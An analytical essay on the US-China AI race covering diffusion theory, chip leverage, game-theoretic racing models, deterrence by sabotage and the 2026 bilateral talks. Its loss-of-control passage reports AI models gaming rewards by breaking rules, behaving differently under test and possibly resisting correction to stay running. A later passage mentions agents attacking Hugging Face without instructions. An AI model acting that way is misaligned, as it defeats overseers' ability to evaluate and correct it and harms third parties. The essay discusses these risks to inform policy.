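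He is arguing against leading-sector theory, the view that a country rises by being first in a few new, fast-growing industries, such as cotton textiles in the 1780s, and earning near-monopoly profits before rivals catch up. On this view, the country gains power early and depends on staying ahead in those industries. The race for the best AI model fits the theory well.

Ding looks instead at general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. These can be improved a great deal, have many uses, and require changes in the industries that adopt them. A factory owner who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which took decades. This also required many ordinary engineers who could adapt the technology to a brewery or a shoe factory. Ding calls the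 schools, training and professional standards that produce these engineers "skill infrastructure", and he thinks it determines which country benefits most.

In his book, Ding tests the two theories on three industrial revolutions. He explained in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* that Britain gained its advantage over France and the Netherlands because iron machine-making slowly spread through its whole economy. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals and had excellent scientists, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts more widely and trained far more mechanical engineers. American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the important innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and automobiles, according to a *New Yorker* article that the book's publisher quotes. In the late twentieth century, Japan took the lead in memory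 chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to become the world's leading economy. It did not, and Ding argues this was because American companies computerized more widely.

Three cases are not many, and each has other explanations. The United States had a bigger home market than Germany, and Japan's property crash would have hurt the economy however well its firms used computers. Still, they refute the idea that the country with the best inventions always wins.

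A little arithmetic shows why the follower can come out ahead. Write a country's gain from a technology as

*G* = *a* × *p*

where *a* is the share of its economy that uses the technology well and *p* is how much more productive those users become. Suppose the leader's AI makes its users 10% more productive and a quarter of its economy uses it. Its output rises by 2.5%. If the follower's weaker AI adds only 8% but half of its economy uses it, its output rises by 4%. These numbers are invented, but small differences in *p* and large differences in *a* are what Ding finds in the historical record. The same goes for armies. Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for American companies, notes that a model can need over 12 months of certification before the American military may use it on classified networks. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*,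 cites reports that planners of recent operations against Iran used a model that was already 20 months old. A six-month lead at the frontier does little for a soldier who has to wait that long.

### Which country is spreading AI faster

Chinese policy follows something close to Ding's advice. In August 2025 the government published its AI Plus plan, whose name echoes the Internet Plus program of 2015. The plan aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach a 70% penetration rate by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a Russian-language summary of a *Foreign Policy* article, adds that nobody outside the government knows exactly what the rate measures. A phone with an AI assistant might count, in which case 90% would be easy to reach and would be weak evidence of higher productivity. The plan's purposes are clearer, and include more productive industry,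 relief for an aging workforce, and the spread of Chinese technical standards abroad. China's new Five-Year Plan also makes AI Plus a goal for the economy, science and government.

Some Western writers, including Klaassen and McDonald (2026) in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, think China may already be years ahead in deploying AI. Klaassen and McDonald cite Ding's book in support. China has 18 fully automated port terminals and is building 27 more. About 260 hospitals use DeepSeek's models. In a 2025 survey by the public relations firm Edelman, 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States.

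Ding disagrees with them about China. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he finds that the country has been slow to adopt other information technologies, that regulation gets in the way, and that it lacks skilled people. He told The Wire China that the United States is better than China at spreading important technologies. So the same theory supports opposite forecasts, depending on whose adoption figures one believes.

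Klaassen and McDonald's figures are poor. They report that only 40% of firms in the United States and Europe have integrated AI into their work, but they give no matching figure for Chinese firms, so readers cannot tell who is ahead. One of their best examples is Agent Hospital, a Tsinghua University project whose virtual doctors, they say, treat thousands of patients a day with 93% accuracy. In the research that made the project known, the patients were also simulated, and the 93% was a score on exam questions.

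Even the gap in robot installations nearly disappears after adjusting for the size of each country's manufacturing workforce. Klaassen and McDonald put manufacturing employment at 105 million in China and 13 million in the United States. Dividing Kahl's installation figures by these gives about 2.9 new robots per thousand manufacturing workers in China and 2.7 in the United States. China installed more robots in 2024 mostly because it has eight times as many factory workers. The size of that workforce matters a great deal for how many drones China could build in a war. But Ding's theory is about how thoroughly a country adopts a technology, and by that standard the robot figures give China only a slight edge for the year.

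Industrial robots are also only one use of AI, and many contain little AI. American companies are likely to do better in software, law and finance, which make up much of the American economy. I don't think anyone has shown that China is ahead in spreading AI through its economy as a whole. China has the clearer plan and the larger industrial base, but Ding thinks the United States is better placed, and it has a good record with computers.

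### Setting the rules without conquest

If nobody dominates by force, the largest remaining prize is influence over how other countries use AI. David Sacks defines success by market share. He says the United States is winning if 80% of the world runs on American chips, clouds and models, and losing if 80% runs on Chinese ones. Market share gives a country power over rules in several ways, some of which give more control than others.

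Technical standards are agreements about how equipment connects, how it handles data and how buyers test it for safety. A company whose methods become the standard has products ready to sell, while its rivals must redesign theirs. Governments can also write standards to keep a supplier out. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* recommends a similar approach, in which the United States and its allies would set security standards for trusted networks. This would create a market without China that is large enough for their own firms to invest in. Rhodium, a research firm that advises businesses on China, argues that China needs foreign markets to profit from its advantages in hardware. Such standards bind only the countries that accept them, and a government that wants cheap equipment may reject them.

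Chips and cloud services create a stronger dependence because the customer needs the supplier every day. A country cannot stockpile next year's answers from a model in an American data center the way it can stockpile oil. Washington already uses this position. Through export controls, it decides which American models the public may use, which go only to approved users and which nobody may have, according to *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026). A government whose hospitals and tax office run on an American model will hesitate to defy the United States on other issues.

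China's cheap open-weight models have spread widely but give it little of the leverage that a cloud provider has. Graylin counts more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models and over 180,000 variants built from them. Qwen has also spread to the United States, where Airbnb uses it in customer service, as Brookings notes. But once somebody has downloaded a model, its maker cannot switch it off, raise its price or see what people do with it. China still gains goodwill, familiarity and customers for its other products. MacCarthy reports that Beijing is now moving toward keeping its most capable models closed, which would win back some control but give up the openness that made them popular.

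China can reach poorer countries by offering to build infrastructure along with supplying models. Kahl describes a subsidized "AI in a box" that includes good-enough models and chips, the data center, the power supply, the telecommunications network and, if necessary, the road to the site. He expects American companies to leave out much of Africa because they go where there are paying customers. The buyer of such a package depends on China for repairs, spare parts and credit for many years, even if the model is free.

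Norms can also come built into a system. Kahl's students wrote memos about an imaginary crisis in the South China Sea, asked one American and one Chinese model how China would respond, and got very different answers. Chinese models tend to avoid questions about Tiananmen Square or Taiwan, or to repeat the Party's position, and a student who relied on one might never learn that an international tribunal rejected China's maritime claims in 2016. Surveillance systems can have a more direct effect, since a police force that buys facial recognition and linked databases can do things it could not do before. For models, though, the effect is easier to undo than Kahl suggests. Anyone with the weights can retrain them, as the American search company Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1 in 2025 to remove its censorship.

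### The choice in Abu Dhabi

The United Arab Emirates shows how these pressures combine. G42, the leading AI company in Abu Dhabi, used equipment from Huawei, China's largest telecom equipment maker, and had Chinese investments. It also wanted advanced Nvidia chips, which required American export licenses, and American officials feared the technology would leak to China. In late 2023 the company said it would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not keep working with both sides. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 the following April.

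The United States had changed the Emirates' choice of suppliers without threatening force or binding them to a general treaty, because it controlled something China could not replace. The Emirates gained from the bargain too, and access to American chips became central to their talks with Trump, as it did for Saudi Arabia. Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* puts planned Emirati and Saudi investment in AI at over £100 billion.

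But the UAE still used Chinese AI after removing Chinese machines. In September 2025 G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They could use Qwen's weights without asking the US or Chinese government. The Austrian institute oiip describes the options for countries like this as different forms of "managed dependency". Its paper *The Great AI Game* argues that such countries can get AI good enough for their purposes without building frontier models, though it treats the contest between the two great powers as first-past-the-post.

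The United States would have less leverage in Abu Dhabi if Huawei could supply comparable chips in quantity, and much less in a country too poor to buy Nvidia's. Supplying chips could therefore let the United States set rules for a generation, but it would have to stay ahead of Huawei as a supplier, and China could be setting different rules in nearby countries.

### Epochal stakes and no outright winner

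Bill Drexel thinks the consequences could be larger than trade and diplomacy even if neither side wins. He wrote *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that takes money from defense and technology companies. He compares AI with nuclear weapons and spaceflight, which changed the human condition in ways that had little to do with who was ahead. The United States soon lost its nuclear advantage, and the two superpowers settled into decades of stalemate, but their behavior in those decades shaped the politics of every other country.

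He expects AI to have such effects in four areas. It could change what people accept in war, such as whether a machine may decide to kill. It could give governments new ways to watch and control their citizens, an area where he thinks China has a clear plan and democracies have none. It could speed up genetics and so let parents or governments select and alter the traits of future children. And it could cause catastrophes, through accidents in biology, cyberattacks or nuclear command, or through systems that escape control. A norm on any of these could last for generations. If many countries came to accept state-directed genetic selection, for example, it would matter little afterward whether the US or China had the better chatbot.

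Drexel nonetheless wants the United States to pursue "decisive technical superiority". He rates the chances of US-China cooperation as poor in all four areas, from "negligible" on state power to "medium-low" on catastrophic risks, and he thinks near-equality would produce a race to the bottom in ethics and safety. His history does not support the recommendation very well. If the nuclear lead vanished quickly, a lead in software might too, and norms would then depend on the diplomacy he has little hope for. His case explains why the stakes are high better than it explains how to win. It also shows that someone can reject the idea of a finish line and still want the United States to advance as fast as possible.

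### Technologies that could not improve themselves

The most serious reply to diffusion theory is that its evidence comes from technologies that could not improve themselves. People had to design better electrical generators, and they worked slowly enough that American firms had time to adopt what Europeans had invented. AI already does part of the work of building its successors. If it did most of that work, the leader's technology might improve faster than a follower could adopt the previous version.

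In the formula above, the adoption share *a* can never exceed 100%, but productivity *p* has no ceiling. A follower whose model is half as productive as the leader's can match the leader by having twice the adoption. But if the leader's AI were ten times as productive as the follower's and only a quarter of the leader's economy used it, a follower that used its own AI in every office and factory would still be well behind. Some important uses also need very little diffusion. An AI laboratory can adopt its own model the day training finishes, and so can a unit of military hackers.

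Defenders of diffusion theory have two good answers. First, earlier general-purpose technologies also contributed to their own improvement. Machine tools were used to make better machine tools, and engineers have designed computer chips on computers for decades. People remained part of the process, and rivals could buy the tools, which may be why no country gained a commanding lead in either technology. Second, *p* measures what users gain, which depends on factories and supplies as well as on how capable the model is.

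In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman say the choice between the theories depends on how hard it is to catch up. When catching up is easy, they write, the contest is mostly about spreading one's systems abroad before the rival does. When it is hard, a country should put more effort into protecting the chips and knowledge that let its advances build on each other. Self-improving AI would make catching up hard only if followers could not copy it, buy it or start the same process themselves. More and more Chinese scientists see self-improvement as a promising path, according to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*.

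## The case that racing is the greater danger

People who oppose the race accept more of Aschenbrenner's forecast than Kahl or Ding does. They think AI could become powerful enough for one country to dominate the rest, and conclude that hurrying to build it is more dangerous than letting a rival stay close. Rendall and colleagues warn that China might overtake the United States, that the race might start a war, and that the winner might lose control of its AI.

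These dangers affect the earlier inequality, in which racing is worthwhile when *q* × *D* > *r* × *V*. If China might win anyway, *q* is lower because racing does less to raise the chance of American leadership. The risks of war and loss of control both raise *r*, the chance of shared catastrophe that racing adds.

A fairly small group of people makes this case. The philosopher Leonard Dung, one of Rendall's co-authors, also wrote *Against racing to AGI* with Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum. He contributed to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) as well, which argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. None of them sells AI, though some work for organizations that exist to reduce its risks. Their agreement adds little independent evidence, so the arguments have to be judged on their merits.

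### Defeat, war and loss of control

A race has at most one winner, and it may not be the country that started it. An American government that declares a race also gives China a reason to compete. Rendall and colleagues think that China may feel compelled to do so if the American story of a race takes hold, even if it is not racing now. China would then compete with the power stations, factories and spies that worried Aschenbrenner. In that case *q* could even be negative, because racing would have provoked a rival that was content to follow.

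War could come long before superintelligence. Armies that want to act faster than their enemies hand more decisions to software, which leaves their leaders less time to think in a crisis. Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear launches. But the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating them, and a weaker state that was falling further behind might want something similar.

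AI also makes the balance of power harder to judge. Governments can count bombers and missile silos by satellite, but they have only imprecise tests for AI capability. Two governments could look at the same models and each expect to win. One might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its networks. A government that expects a rival to pull ahead permanently may also prefer to fight early, as some states have done before. Taiwan adds to the danger because China claims the island, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

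In an AI race, unlike earlier arms races, developers could lose control of what they build. They train advanced models partly by rewarding good results, but many different aims can produce the same good behavior in training. Models also find unintended ways to earn rewards, sometimes by breaking rules meant to constrain them. Frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes act differently as a result, so a good test result is weaker evidence than it looks. A very capable system with slightly wrong aims might resist correction, even if it isn't conscious and doesn't hate people, because gaining resources and staying switched on help with almost any aim.

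Nobody knows how likely this is. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would appear by 2043, though people might still be able to stop such a system. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that year, thought it was hard to be extremely confident that power-seeking AI poses either a large existential risk or none.

Racing raises the risk in fairly ordinary ways. It leaves less time for safety research, pulls money and staff away from it, and encourages secrecy, which makes public debate and joint research harder. It also gives more influence to the least cautious developer. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is about 40%. (A 2020 study counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, though only a few can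 now afford to compete at the frontier.)

### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) assumes that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. Anyone who wants to race for national security has to believe something similar, so the paper examines what else would follow from these assumptions.

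If an American superintelligence would make China's nuclear deterrent useless, China has a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds. It might judge a limited attack, perhaps a cyberattack, less dangerous than waiting. The United States could avoid this if China did not understand the stakes, but then there would be no race to win. It could also avoid an attack by keeping the project secret, but that seems implausible when the project needs enormous data centers, and even the first Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. China might also hold back if it thought it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be too close for either side to spare time for safety.

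Espionage creates a similar dilemma. If Chinese spies can steal the research, the American lead disappears, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a lead becomes decisive only if AI improves extremely fast. If progress were gradual, rivals would see the danger coming and have time to copy the work or interfere with it. But the fast progress that racers need also makes AI hardest to control. Methods that work on one model may fail on a far more capable one, and engineers would have very little time to find new ones.

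Even if the United States avoided both war and loss of control over its AI, a coup at home would become much easier. The company, project leader or security agency that controlled the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over China.

This reasoning is hard to fault if both premises are granted, but it applies only to people who accept them. Kahl doesn't expect a decisive advantage, so he could accept the logic and still want the United States to compete hard. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

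### Two versions of the game

Even if a race is bad for everyone, rational governments might still run it, depending on how they rank the possible outcomes. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the ranking that racers seem to have in mind. Each country would most like to race alone. Its second choice is that nobody races, its third is that both do, and its last is to hold back while the other races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and three RAND researchers, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), use the term in the title of their study, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*.

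Katzke and Futerman think the countries are in a trust dilemma, in which each country's first choice is that nobody races. The table gives the two sets of payoffs. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

| What the countries do | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 10 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other |
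| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had held back. In the trust dilemma, racing is better only if the rival races. If the rival holds back, a country gets 10 by also holding back and 2 by racing.

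Which game applies depends mostly on whether winning alone is better than having no race. Katzke and Futerman say it isn't, because they assume that governments mainly want to survive. Winning makes a secure country little safer, while war or loss of control could destroy it. A government that also wants dominance might disagree. If it valued joint restraint at 10, dominance at 12 and catastrophe at 0, it would prefer to race alone whenever it put the chance of catastrophe below about 17%. Trump's talk of "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance suggests that at least one government wants more than safety.

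Countries in a trust dilemma can still race if they don't trust each other. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a country should hold back if the chance that its rival will do the same is above 1 in 9. They argue that inspections could therefore be far from perfect. But the threshold is this low because a country loses so little by holding back alone, getting 0 instead of the 1 it would get by racing too. If it valued that outcome at −50, because it meant permanent subjection, it would need to be about 86% sure that its rival would hold back. Katzke and Futerman can reply that a race between two nuclear powers is nearly as bad as subjection. But someone who expects such a race to end well will want much better inspections.

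Inspections can also expose military secrets. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman use, found that arms control is rare because inspectors must see enough to confirm compliance without learning those secrets. That is easiest when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and a country does not use it everywhere. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general meets neither condition. They think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need very large, visible data centers that could be kept apart from the computers armies use.

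That argument was more convincing when Katzke and Futerman finished their paper in December 2024 than it is now. Companies increasingly use their commercial models to help build the next ones, so an inspector might find it hard to tell ordinary work from a forbidden project. They also acknowledge that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would make control harder. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

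### How hostility uses up a lead

Both of these games treat racing as a yes-or-no choice between equals. *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, treats safety as a matter of degree and shows how much a lead matters.

In one model of an AI race, two teams know each other's capabilities. Each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI will be safe if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team whose capability minus *s* is higher. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the other team wins safely, the loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. At *e* = 0, a team values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers that victory as bad as a disaster.

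Suppose the leader is ahead by *L* and chooses safety *s*. The follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *L*, which is then what winning is worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*). The follower will stand aside as long as

*s* × (1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *L*

which simplifies to *s* ≤ *L* / *e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses *s* = *L* / *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

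With a lead of 0.2 and hostility of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If hostility falls to 0.4, the leader raises its safety level to 0.5. The follower could then win by dropping its own safety level to 0.3, for an expected payoff of 0.3. It gets the same payoff by standing aside (0.5 × 0.6), so it gains nothing by lowering its safety level.

| Lead | Safety if *e* = 1 | Safety if *e* = 0.4 | Safety if *e* = 0.2 |
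|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

Both camps can use this result. Aschenbrenner and Amodei are right that a larger lead increases safety, which is a reason to keep advanced chips from a rival. But greater hostility reduces it. If chip controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and also raised hostility from 0.4 to 0.7, safety would fall from 0.5 to about 0.43. In this model, a policy that widens the lead makes the leader safer only if the lead grows by a larger percentage than hostility does.

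Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman give both teams the same *e*, but the calculation depends on the follower's value. If America leads, its safety depends on how much China minds an American victory, so American talk of domination makes America less safe even if nobody acts on it. In a 2024 essay, Amodei hoped that democracies could use AI to win "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", recalling the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman point out that such language gives China and Russia a clear reason to fear for their security. A Chinese official who takes this language literally would put China's *e* close to 1.

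Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that danger in their model rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A team that can see how far behind it is knows how much safety it must give up to win. Inspectors may therefore do more good by confirming that nobody is building a forbidden system than by publishing each side's progress.

The model's numbers cannot be applied directly to real countries, because nobody can say whether the present American lead is 0.2 or 0.02 on the model's scale. The model also lets teams choose only once and leaves out theft and war. In practice, some precautions, such as better security against spies, may protect a lead as well as use it up.

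### Deterrence by sabotage

The threat that rivals would attack a project close to success might deter countries from seeking dominance through AI. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI. They modeled the idea on nuclear deterrence, with each country holding back because it expects its rivals to sabotage its project.

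Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warned that officials in a race might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind. Wang's part in this warning is odd, given his newspaper advertisement urging Trump to win the AI war. Now Meta's chief AI officer, Wang wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a vastly smarter superintelligence, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

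Nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone would know that a nuclear attack had happened. A dangerous training run is much harder to recognize, and rivals may disagree about whether anyone has crossed the line. Cyberattacks might not stop a determined project, and physical attacks on a nuclear power's territory could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent. Rendall and colleagues, citing Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also argue against relying on such threats in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

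These doubts also weaken part of the case against racing. If policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction, or cannot destroy a rival's program, preventive war is less likely than Katzke and Futerman suggest. Rendall and colleagues admit this, but add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that leaders might take similar risks if they saw an intelligence explosion under way in a rival's laboratories. The danger of deliberate preventive war is probably small today, but it would probably rise quickly if there were evidence that one side was about to win, so it would be better to have rules in place before then.

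### Spending a lead on safety

Defenders of racing can accept most of these dangers and still want to stay ahead. Aschenbrenner wrote that the leader could "cash in" part of its lead by pausing to make its systems safe, and Amodei's plan for a limited slowdown rests on the same idea. A country that is level with its rival has no lead to give up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out a related argument that safety researchers may need advanced models, both to study and to use as research tools. On that view, a country that falls behind also becomes less able to make AI safe.

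Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan depends on several things going well. China must not attack while the United States pulls ahead, and it must then accept American safety rules or submit to force. An American monopoly must not produce a dictator in Washington. Above all, the United States must want to slow down once it is ahead.

In September 2026, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and put its lead over China in AI at one to two years, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He treated the lead as a reason not to slow down or share. A lead allows a country to be careful, but a government that wants to stay as far ahead as possible will never use it that way.

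Companies have been more willing. Anthropic might not have delayed its next model if a rival had been only days behind. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that OpenAI closed its "Superalignment" team in 2024, after promising it a fifth of the company's secured computing power. According to press reports, OpenAI did not keep that promise.

The racers' other reply is that if the United States stopped, China would take the lead. Katzke and Futerman's own example shows why this argument appeals to governments. In it, the United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it expects would lead to either loss of control or Chinese domination. It considers those outcomes equally bad, so it builds because 10% is the lower risk.

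The same figures favor restraint for someone who cares mainly about human survival. If a Chinese project would also have a 10% chance of escaping control, the chance of an uncontrolled superintelligence would be 2% if the United States held back and 10% if it went ahead. Most governments will not accept domination in exchange for that reduction in risk. But they might accept an agreement that brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10%, because holding back would then be in America's own interest too.

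Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified if the other side is certain to race. But they deny that China is certain to race, and they argue that US actions influence China's. The case against racing therefore supports seeking a deal with China much more strongly than it supports the United States stopping alone.

Rendall and colleagues also recommend joint research on AI safety, which might succeed even if limits on capability fail. If both countries learned to control advanced systems, whichever built one first would be more likely to use that knowledge. Neither would have to stop development or reveal its best model, although some safety methods would probably also make a rival's products more useful.

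### The 2026 talks

The two governments opened a new dialogue on AI in September 2026, shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) in United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), in Global Times, reports that China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations. The men in charge were therefore mainly trade negotiators. Only weeks earlier, Bessent had been warning Americans about a Chinese victory in the race.

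After the summit, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence". Less than two weeks earlier, a Chinese spokesperson had responded to Amodei's essay by complaining about fearmongering. Beijing seems willing to discuss the dangers of AI with Washington but not to accept a slowdown that comes with tighter chip controls.

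An incident channel could help even between countries that are racing. If AI agents from an American company attacked a Chinese bank without instructions, much as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a prompt warning might keep Beijing from treating the attack as an act of war. That would work only if someone answered the warning and knew what to do next. In mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

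Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. He called this one of the trip's main achievements (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. China's account was broader and vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control" (English wording from Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

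The understanding is broader but much less clear than the one Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure might simply come to rely on the machine's advice. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

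Even if both armies kept to the understanding, it would reduce only the danger that automated weapons start or escalate a war. It does not slow the development of more capable models, and Bessent said that competition for AI supremacy would continue as before. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in data centers abroad. Bessent's own Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written that rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. After his return, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but also repeated that whoever wins the technology wins (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*, The Epoch Times).

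Bessent said on November 10 that the dialogue would also cover more ambitious subjects, including how to assess advanced models before release and keep people in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The two sides set the second round for November 27. Shared methods for testing models would be a modest start on the inspections Katzke and Futerman have in mind, and would require little trust between the two countries.

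Even the simpler military agreements are taking time. In September the governments agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. By early December officers from both sides had met in Washington and Shanghai, but disagreements within the American administration were slowing work on an accident-prevention memorandum, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

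## The case that the race is largely a story, and what China is doing

Most of the people discussed so far treat the United States and China as rivals in the same contest. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of frontier AI, thinks Americans largely invented that contest. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," he wrote in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), and he found the stronger versions of the race story almost exclusively in the West. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes a long extract, with his view that the race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

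He used to put this less strongly. In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), he and Stephen Cave warned that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely. But they added that the talk reflected real shifts in strategy, including the ambitious goals China had announced. People with something to gain may well have spread the story, but it could still be right about China.

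### Who told the story and what they wanted

*When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), which Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote with three co-authors, traces the story through American politics. It compares public statements in advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings with the contracts, laws and money the speakers wanted. One of the co-authors drew on the paper for the May 2026 article in Transformer, a publication about AI policy.

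Talk of a US-China AI race starts with a plan published in 2017 by the State Council, China's cabinet, to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year the defense consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS ran a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* describing a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race. By 2019 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, had noticed that the loudest talk of a race came mostly from that industry and the American defense establishment.

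The table gives some of Transformer's examples.

| Year | Speaker | Use of China | What the speaker wanted or stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Told intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook | Told senators that limits on facial recognition and similar technology would put America behind | Lighter regulation after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal |
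| 2021 | A national commission on AI under Eric Schmidt | Said that China's progress "should concern all Americans" | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties with commercial suppliers, tighter controls on chipmaking tools |
| 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in AI start-ups | Paid for a website saying that a California safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | No compulsory safety tests |
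| 2025 | OpenAI | Mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the AI Action Plan | Faster data center construction, more government customers, freer use of copyrighted material |
| 2025 | Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz | Launched a political fund against policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority" | Friendly candidates in the 2026 elections |

Some of these speakers look opportunistic. Two years before his testimony, Zuckerberg jogged around Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government. One official who looked into Altman's claim about a Chinese Manhattan Project later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

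Companies that supply the armed forces had a more direct interest. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would. Palantir won Defense Department contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million in 2022. In February 2025 Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said "we are at war with China" on a call with Wall Street analysts (Povolny, 2025, *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*). Analysts would naturally connect a war with future sales.

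Most of the officials who designed the export controls had nothing to sell. Several of the people behind the Biden administration's chip controls of October 2022 had worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research center, or in the White House science office. After ChatGPT appeared, the belief spread among such officials that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to build it would dominate. Axios reported in January 2025 that Biden's senior staff privately calculated every move to keep China from "beating us to the AI punch". These officials may have been wrong, but lobbying for contracts does not explain their beliefs.

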